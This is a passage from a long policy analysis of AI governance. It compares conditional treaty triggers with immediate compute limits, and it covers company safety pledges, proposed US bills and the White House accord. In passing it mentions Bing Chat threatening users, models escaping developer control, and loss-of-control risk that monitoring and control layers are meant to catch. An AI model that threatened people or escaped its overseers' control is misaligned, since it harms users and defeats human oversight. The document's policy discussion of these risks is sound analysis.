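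If a binding limit is certain to pass, x needs to be 0.61, as in the first calculation. If the limit has a one-half chance of passing, x needs to be only 0.33, and three chances of 0.7 multiplied together give about 0.34. If the chance is one in ten, x needs to be about 0.11. The weaker the political support for immediate limits, the less the preparations have to achieve. In September 2026 Trump rejected any slowdown, so this is probably the strongest current argument for the conditional position.

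But a government can prepare while others campaign for a limit, and doing both is best if neither effort hinders the other. If the campaign fails, the government still has its preparations. The two conflict only if preparing makes a binding limit less likely, for instance because a minister can cite a new institute as proof that the government has already acted.

Suppose x is only 0.2 and a campaign without preparations has a 0.5 chance of securing a limit, for an expected cost of 15. Adding preparations lowers the expected cost to 14.2 if the chance of a limit stays the same. If they reduce that chance below 0.375, they do more harm than good. They might instead raise the chance, because governments that can already verify a limit have one less reason to refuse it.

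In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that he expected company policies to make effective regulation more likely, and that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made it harder. He also thought that a durable, well-enforced global pause covering hardware would reduce the risk more than even very good company policies, though it would be difficult and costly. So supporters and opponents of preparation can agree on what would be safest even if they disagree about what governments can be persuaded to do.

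### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation is biased against preparation because it assumes that a limit imposed today would work perfectly. Today's limit would also need verification to work and promises to be kept. If each has a 0.85 chance, binding now costs 10 and still leaves 28 percent of the danger in place. Its expected cost rises to about 15.6, and preparing has the lower expected cost once x is above 0.30. An advocate of early limits can reply that the chances for an early limit should be higher, because inspectors would have years to improve their methods before the danger arrived.

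Another simplification favours preparation. The calculation assigns no cost to the later limit when it fails, but a government may well impose the limit too late and bear its cost as well as the catastrophe. Including that cost raises the required x from 0.61 to 0.65, so three chances of 0.85 each are no longer enough.

The burden of a limit may also change with time. It could be lighter later because officials would know which models to restrict, or heavier because hospitals and armies would by then rely on those models. The three chances may be correlated. A frightening public accident would make the danger easy to recognise and the promise easier to keep, while a danger that only a few testers could see would make both harder.

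Finally, the calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose that when the danger is not real, a misleading test result still brings in the limit one time in ten. This adds 0.8 to the expected loss from preparing, enough to make binding now the better choice when each chance is 0.85. But a trigger that never gives a false alarm will probably miss real dangers as well. If accepting those false alarms raised the chance of recognising a real danger from 0.85 to 0.95, the expected loss from preparing would fall to about 9.4, lower than with no false alarms. With these numbers, a missed danger is so much worse than an unnecessary limit that the parties should prefer a sensitive trigger, at least until repeated false alarms make governments less willing to obey it.

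## Ways to write a trigger into an agreement

How easily a trigger goes off depends on its wording. A clause that officials could apply has to specify what the trigger is, who decides that it has occurred, what limit follows, how soon the limit starts and how it ends. None of the leading designs specifies all five in enough detail for governments to sign it as it stands.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

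The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would require supervision of every model above a compute threshold from the first day, but would require a pause only after a finding of unacceptable risk. That risk may come from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use.

Institutes or other public bodies test each supervised model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. They may also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level. Nuclear regulators already use such levels. The American regulator, for example, aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and management, including its emergency plans and its staff's attitude to safety. Cloud companies must identify their customers.

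The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions make the states responsible for carrying out a pause. An institute's finding would therefore oblige a government to act, and the pause would depend on the government doing so.

Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the compute threshold and would let the institutes set and revise it. The proposals they review differ widely: Miotti and Wasil suggest 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, ten thousand times as much. Heim and Koessler, whom they cite, argue that officials should revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. States rarely amend a treaty that fast, so it makes sense to let technical staff set the number.

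The wording causes more trouble when tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". In the next sentence, they require a pause if the institutes determine that it does pose one. This leaves unclear what happens to a model when the institutes have reached neither conclusion.

The literature is split on who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, so he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence of safety, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet show how a model reaches its conclusions. Today's tests cannot certify any model as safe, so if developers had to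 prove safety to a strict standard, the treaty would stop every model above the threshold from the first day and would no longer be conditional in practice.

The proposal also has no voting rule. Suppose the British institute considers an American model dangerous and the American institute disagrees. If one institute's finding is enough, a government could use its institute to hold back a foreign competitor. If the finding must be unanimous, the developer's home institute has a veto. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the United States and China would probably not let smaller countries outvote them on this.

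The pause applies only to the model that the institutes judged dangerous. A competitor with a similar model could continue until testers judged that model dangerous too, so a company could lose its lead by honestly reporting a dangerous result. Negotiators could avoid this by extending the pause to every model of similar capability, but this would also stop developers whose models nobody has tested yet.

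Scholefield and colleagues set no deadline for the pause and no rule for ending it. Presumably a developer may resume once it has satisfied the institutes, but a government whose leading company has paused would want that in writing. Since the institutes test at intervals, a model could also acquire a dangerous capability between two tests.

Two other proposals in their review differ in whether they set a condition for ending a ban. Cass-Beggs and others would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Above an "unacceptable" level, they would prohibit development until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Tolga Bilge sets both thresholds by compute, reserving models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and unconditionally banning those above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Bilge's ban is easier to apply, because inspectors can estimate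 compute without agreeing on what is dangerous. But a compute threshold gives no reason to lift the ban later, whereas a limit tied to risk can end when the risk falls. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory.

### The MIRI draft, which halts development first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement whose limits would apply without a finding of danger. Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP as soon as the agreement took effect. Runs between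 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

These limits are low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Neither model would have reached PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Companies could keep using the models they already had, but anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

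The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in four years what takes 81 times as much compute today, and a single large discovery could suddenly weaken the cap. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the cap last.

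They oppose waiting mainly because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Even if the tests were perfect, they argue, once developers have trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive inspections. If the model can do AI research, it may also find methods that make up for limits on hardware. A conditional treaty can avoid these problems only if its trigger goes off before the dangerous model exists. Testing during training helps, as does a buffer like Karnofsky's, but a wide buffer brings the treaty closer to an immediate limit.

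The condition in the MIRI draft governs when the limits end. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift them once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls prevent misuse. They leave the exact conditions open. Weakening the limits would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so development stays restricted if the two disagree about the evidence. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers could continue if disagreement blocked a finding of danger.

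Leaving is also difficult. A state has to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The other members could still act against it if they found credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the resulting sanctions. They also acknowledge that their agreement gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and currently lacks political support.

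Their appendix describes a hypothetical path of six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about important AI systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
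3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify how chips are being used.
4. The binding agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and concentrated power, and build systems for responding to emergencies.
6. They put the solutions into practice and allow the safe development of superintelligence.

The first three stages look much like the preparations that supporters of the conditional position want. Governments move from one stage to the next as political will grows, so no test result obliges them to reach the fourth. The fifth stage shows that governments can also prepare under a binding agreement, while its limits protect them from the danger they are preparing for. Some verification tools could also come later. Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips, and over time engineers would develop tamper-resistant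 monitoring built into the chips, which would permit more uses with fewer inspections.

Even the MIRI group expects governments to track chips and try out inspections before any limits become binding. The remaining disagreement between the two camps is over how good those tools must be before the limits start, and whether governments should then wait for a test result.

### Amodei's five principles

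On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out an early outline for legislation in the United States. It would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarise his five principles:

1. Risk assessment. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
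2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for biological, cyber, national-security and loss-of-control risks. Regulators can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. The first step of his September plan becomes a legal duty for every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company has to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
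5. Pacing. Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that crosses a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute and would let a qualified agency, such as the American AI institute, set the thresholds. He doesn't propose specific ones. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

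The power to block a model after a bad test works much like the pause in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, with a regulator in place of the network of institutes. It goes further by explicitly covering internal use, which matters because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

The waiting period is the most original of the five. It starts without any finding of danger and ends automatically unless the agency extends it. It also slows a fast developer more than a slow one. Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of model and needs the previous generation throughout. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about nine months, so the company builds four generations in three years instead of six. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would reduce the number from twelve a year to three. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four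 generations a year however fast research became, and a 60-day wait about six.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, alongside a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, which is a very weak limit. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says the period may grow and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

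A waiting period also has gaps. The company can keep working with its previous model, and nothing limits how much more capable each generation may be. Somebody must also decide what counts as "much more capable", or a developer could advance in steps too small to trigger the waiting period. An agency considering an extension would need a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. One possible measure comes from METR, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

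The blogger thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they can be enforced. He asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough, since a company could choose to satisfy only the letter of the requirement. He points out that Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and keeps another for its own decisions. The objection is strongest against the reports. A regulator that can block training can punish a company for an evasive report, provided the law is clear about what the company must show.

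### Limits relative to people

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for common standards. There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

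Altman and Brockman justify the first principle by arguing that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to end the limits. They would raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people themselves become more capable.

They suggest perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations, and call it "our closest approximation of model IQ". To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models. The statement gives no number for the threshold and no test of monitorability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that one possible milestone in Pachocki's earlier essay was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written chain of reasoning.

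Pachocki's figures show why perplexity appeals to OpenAI as a measure. The company tracks its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, though nobody could have predicted that they would appear there. He expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity could stop developers before they reach a danger that nobody had thought to test for. It would also cover gains from better training methods, which a cap on compute does not.

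But Pachocki admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes:

- Companies test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after the initial training. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity.
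- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, smaller improvements would correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

The missed progress is probably the most serious problem for a trigger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the gains in that period came from later training and from reasoning, and a trigger based on perplexity alone could have missed nearly all of them. The unknown floor creates a different problem, because equally spaced thresholds would permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

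Perplexity also fits the first principle poorly because it compares one model with another, while the principle concerns the gap between models and people. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

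### Making the November proposals international

Amodei's five principles are a plan for American law, while Altman and Brockman address AI developers and name no enforcer. Neither proposal would yet bind a company in China.

To make Amodei's waiting period international, other governments would have to pass matching laws and agree on which models it covers. They would also need to see how each company uses its models internally. Satellites and electricity records can help reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show whether engineers have asked a finished model to design its successor. The embedded evaluators could check this in American companies. For an agreement between China and the United States, each country would have to admit evaluators the other trusted.

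Amodei's September essay had already listed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among possible agreements with China, and the 60 to 90 days give negotiators a starting number. But he still wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Beijing would probably demand some relief from those controls in return for accepting a common speed limit from a country that was trying to keep it behind.

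According to Scientific American, Anthropic has also suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on intermediate-range nuclear missile treaties. The precedent is mixed. Scher and colleagues note that the United States left its missile treaty with Russia in 2019, citing Russian violations.

OpenAI's proposal needs more work before governments could adopt it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company measures perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which rivals cannot use. Governments would need a shared test set and would have to keep it secret, because a model trained on it would score misleadingly well. They would then have to choose a first limit, define monitorability and appoint a body to judge both.

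Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could advance the White House Accord, under which American companies agreed to set safety standards. That might give those companies a common measure, but a treaty would still have to make each government responsible for stopping its own developers. The network of institutes in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could do the measuring if the United States and China accepted its findings.

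| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Limit | When it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | AI institutes, with no voting rule | Pause in that model's development | After the finding, with no deadline | No rule given |
| MIRI draft of Scher and colleagues | The agreement's entry into force | No finding needed | Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22, research restrictions | At once | Consensus of the Executive Council, with conditions left open |
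| Waiting period of Amodei | A much more capable new model | A qualified agency can extend the wait | No use of the model to advance its successors, except for safety work | Before the model is used for that purpose | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
| Capability thresholds of Amodei | A capability above the threshold without matching safety | Regulators, using an agency's thresholds | Block on training or deployment | When regulators impose the block | When safety meets the standard |
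| Evolving limits of OpenAI | A threshold in perplexity and other evaluations | Nobody named | No progress beyond the threshold | At the threshold | When developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards, until the next threshold |

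## The objection that waiting for evidence delays law and serves industry

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and Amodei's capability thresholds, development continues until testers find a danger. Critics object to this for two reasons that are easy to confuse. First, AI companies control much of what anyone can learn about their models, so a government that waits for proof may wait too long even if every company is sincere. Second, a company gives up little by promising to accept rules later, and its promise may discourage lawmakers from acting now. This second problem would remain even if the tests were perfect.

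### Who controls the evidence

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote it in early 2025, a few months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill on frontier models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom also called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

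Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that other developers could have learned from. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler bias often remains. There is also no record of a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. Nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

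Much of the research also comes from the companies that new rules would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of computer-science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore overlook risks that nobody has had the means or the motive to study. It will also keep the evidence thin if it waits for more before requiring disclosure.

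Casper and colleagues see the same pattern in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries promoted biased science and then argued that there was too little evidence to act. They ask the reader to guess the sources of three passages, which come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and Lofgren's letter. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

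The comparison shows how an industry can exploit a standard that sounds reasonable. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the danger turned out to be real in all four disputes. People also call for more evidence when a risk has been exaggerated, and in those cases they are justified.

Casper and colleagues propose a remedy that depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their models, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing knowledge and usually cost much less.

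They list fifteen such measures, none of which requires a government to decide first which risks are real. A government could set up an AI institute and register frontier models. Developers would document what each model is for, how much compute they use, how they protect their systems and whether they can shut a model down. They would assess the risks and have outsiders do the same, publish plans for reducing them, and monitor how people use the model after release. Regulators would see the full documents, the public would see a redacted version, and courts could compare one company's records with another's. The remaining measures are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents. By their count, the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place in February 2025. Britain and the United States each had one, an AI institute.

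This puts Casper and colleagues closer to the conditional position than their title suggests, since the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also require tests and audits from the first day. They have a stronger case against governments that fund research, collect voluntary promises and call that preparation. They also have a case against any trigger that depends on tests the companies run and report themselves, since those tests may miss dangers that an honest company hasn't imagined or that a dishonest one has a reason not to look for.

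### What a promise costs

Promising to accept a rule later can cost a company much less than accepting it now. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule would cost a company $10 million if it took effect today. If the company instead promises to accept the rule after a trigger that has a one-in-five chance of occurring, its expected cost is $2 million. If it also sees an even chance of getting out of the promise when the time comes, the expected cost falls to $1 million. In return, it gains goodwill immediately, and legislators may see less need to act. A company might therefore sign whether or not it intends to keep its word, so a government can infer very little about that intention from the signature alone.

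Critics made this charge as soon as companies began publishing if-then commitments. The 2023 essay *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* objects that the policies list worrying capabilities without setting an acceptable level of risk. If a company calls an accident "unlikely" and it happens, nobody can tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had bad luck. The essay also criticizes what it calls the "white knight clause", which lets a careful company continue if a less careful rival is close behind. Every company could use this clause, because every company thinks of itself as the careful one.

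The essay predicts that companies will urge governments to adopt a weak version of these policies, arguing that pausing is unrealistic and would hurt innovation. Policymakers would struggle to tell the weak version from a strong one because the difference lies in details that the policies do not quantify. The essay suggests renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and having each company publish, alongside its own policy, the regulation it believes would be sufficient. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano's defence of the policies, wrote that "RSPs support regulatory capture."

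Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same suspicion to Amodei's September essay. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes but doubts he will keep believing it if it conflicts with Anthropic's commercial plans. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them if they get in its way.

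Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have the threat of heavy government fines behind them, which invited evaluators lack. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply for those employees' jobs, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Amodei's November principles partly answer this, since they would make the evaluators a legal requirement, but the evaluators' pay and independence would still depend on how Congress wrote the law.

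Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do not want to rely on companies' promises. They argue in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes their office's complaint that companies said they would halt if their technology became hard to control, but "none of these companies have taken meaningful steps to back up these words".

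*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was running and had written safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced model. Penalties would include up to twenty years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of American policy.

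Under the bill's pause, delay would hurt companies because they could not resume training models until the regulator was ready. They would therefore want the regulator to work quickly, whereas under a conditional arrangement they can keep training while officials argue about tests and triggers. But a government hostile to AI could put off finishing the rules. The bill also has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

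### California's bill as a test

California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether companies would accept in law what they had promised voluntarily. In Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to publish safety policies and act on them. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety policy, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

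Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill within months of making the promise. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which had passed none. In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments, including less enforcement before harm occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

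A company can sincerely hold to a safety policy and still think a particular law is badly written. But the opponents preferred federal law, so a further test was whether they would work for a strong federal law or only against state ones. By May 2026, major technology companies were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would preempt, or override, state laws, according to policy analysts in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The Senate had earlier rejected a broad preemption measure by 99 votes to 1. When House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, Kleinman wrote in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* that they were acting "at the behest of a handful of Silicon Valley executives".

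Preemption without federal rules would be pure postponement, because it would remove existing law in return for law that may never come. By contrast, in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a trade that included a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models. In exchange, the largest developers would face an audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that supports preemption only on such terms is at least accepting new obligations in return.

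### Amodei's June essay and Anthropic's October bill

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he feared that a law written before the risks were clear would miss the important ones. He wrote that this had happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that mattered very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and incidents.

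Amodei says that he and other safety advocates had until then pursued policies meant to "preserve optionality". He concedes that these policies were not enough, but says they "have felt like all that was possible". He thus admits to the postponement that critics complain about and gives a plausible excuse for it, but he says the excuse no longer applies. Because the risks are "clearly here", he wants binding rules modelled on aviation. Outsiders would have to test frontier models for cyber risks, biological risks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He would still hold stricter measures in reserve for models that resemble nuclear materials more than airliners.

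CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises an October Politico report that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or of causing damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need a judge's order. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

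The grounds for blocking a model do not include automated research, one of the four risks Amodei named in June. They also omit fraud, as Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that even the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the threshold. The damage it did was too small, but the draft refers to the risk of damage above the threshold, so the Commerce Department could still have argued that the models behind the attack posed that risk. It would then have had to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, which is the kind of high standard of proof that Casper and colleagues warn about.

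Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a basis for discussion. He said that its figures came from California law and might need another look, that the company would revise the text on preemption, and that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had recent reason to worry about such abuse, because in June the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done. The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and Obernolte, mainly in its powers to write rules and shut down models. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock as saying that those are also the powers a president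 who disliked a particular company could most easily misuse.

By the time Amodei published his five principles on 30 November, Bullock had become much harsher. Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", he wrote in a post that Common Dreams reproduces, and it had supported only one federal bill, which did not do what Amodei's essay recommends. According to Mother Jones, the company also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which shows how much it cares about the law but not which laws it wants.

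### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, has an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also prescribes no common testing method, according to Kumari, in *US AI accord*.

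On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by the same day how they would put the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and, in words quoted by CNA (2026), "will aim to have" the board committee meet by then. A company that misses a deadline pays no fine. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the controls are any good.

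An earlier set of promises shows how little such pledges may bind companies. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and others joined later. The companies made some progress on security and on testing their models for weaknesses, but less on public reporting. After Trump won the November 2024 election, a reporter asked sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

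It is harder to establish whether the 2026 accord displaced a law. Stricter bills existed, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders in September to fast-track oversight bills. But Trump opposed sweeping federal oversight, and Congress had never passed a federal AI law, so the alternative to the accord may have been no law at all. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the signatories later resist a bill that would make the accord's four layers compulsory, the case that it displaced a law will be much stronger.

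### Promises as prototypes

Supporters of company policies did not claim voluntary commitments would be enough. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the policies as a first step that careful companies could take on their own, and said voluntary commitments would be "insufficient". *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence published the same year by an Anthropic employee, called them a necessary first step and a more concrete policy than the pause campaign had offered. Christiano thought a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. He expected the policies to help because they show legislators what is feasible and give companies and officials practice in the procedures a law would need.

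The underlying disagreement, as a commenter on the 2023 attack pointed out, is about how many chances governments will get to write AI rules. A weak first version is a disaster if AI advances so quickly that they get only one, but they can improve on it if AI's growing economic importance keeps reopening the question. The commenter expected many chances.

Company policies have so far served only partly as prototypes for law. The new state laws require companies to disclose safety procedures that they first wrote voluntarily. They don't require a developer to stop when its protections fall short, which was the most demanding part of the original idea, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause alone. Weak provisions have also spread. Anthropic's federal draft took its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from Californian law, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft uses the same figures. Legislators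 can learn from a first law what works, but companies can also cite it to justify a high threshold.

### Do the companies want to shut out rivals?

Some critics suspect that companies asking for regulation want law soon rather than late, provided that it hurts their competitors more than themselves. Karpf says that Amodei has consistently asked for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as a legal duty to perform tests that it already runs. A rival without those tests would have to pay to develop them.

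Anthropic's proposal exempts small companies, so it does not fit the simplest version of this charge, that large companies want to crush start-ups. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June framework behind the draft bill covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The charge has more force against Amodei's support for export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors, though he gives security reasons for them.

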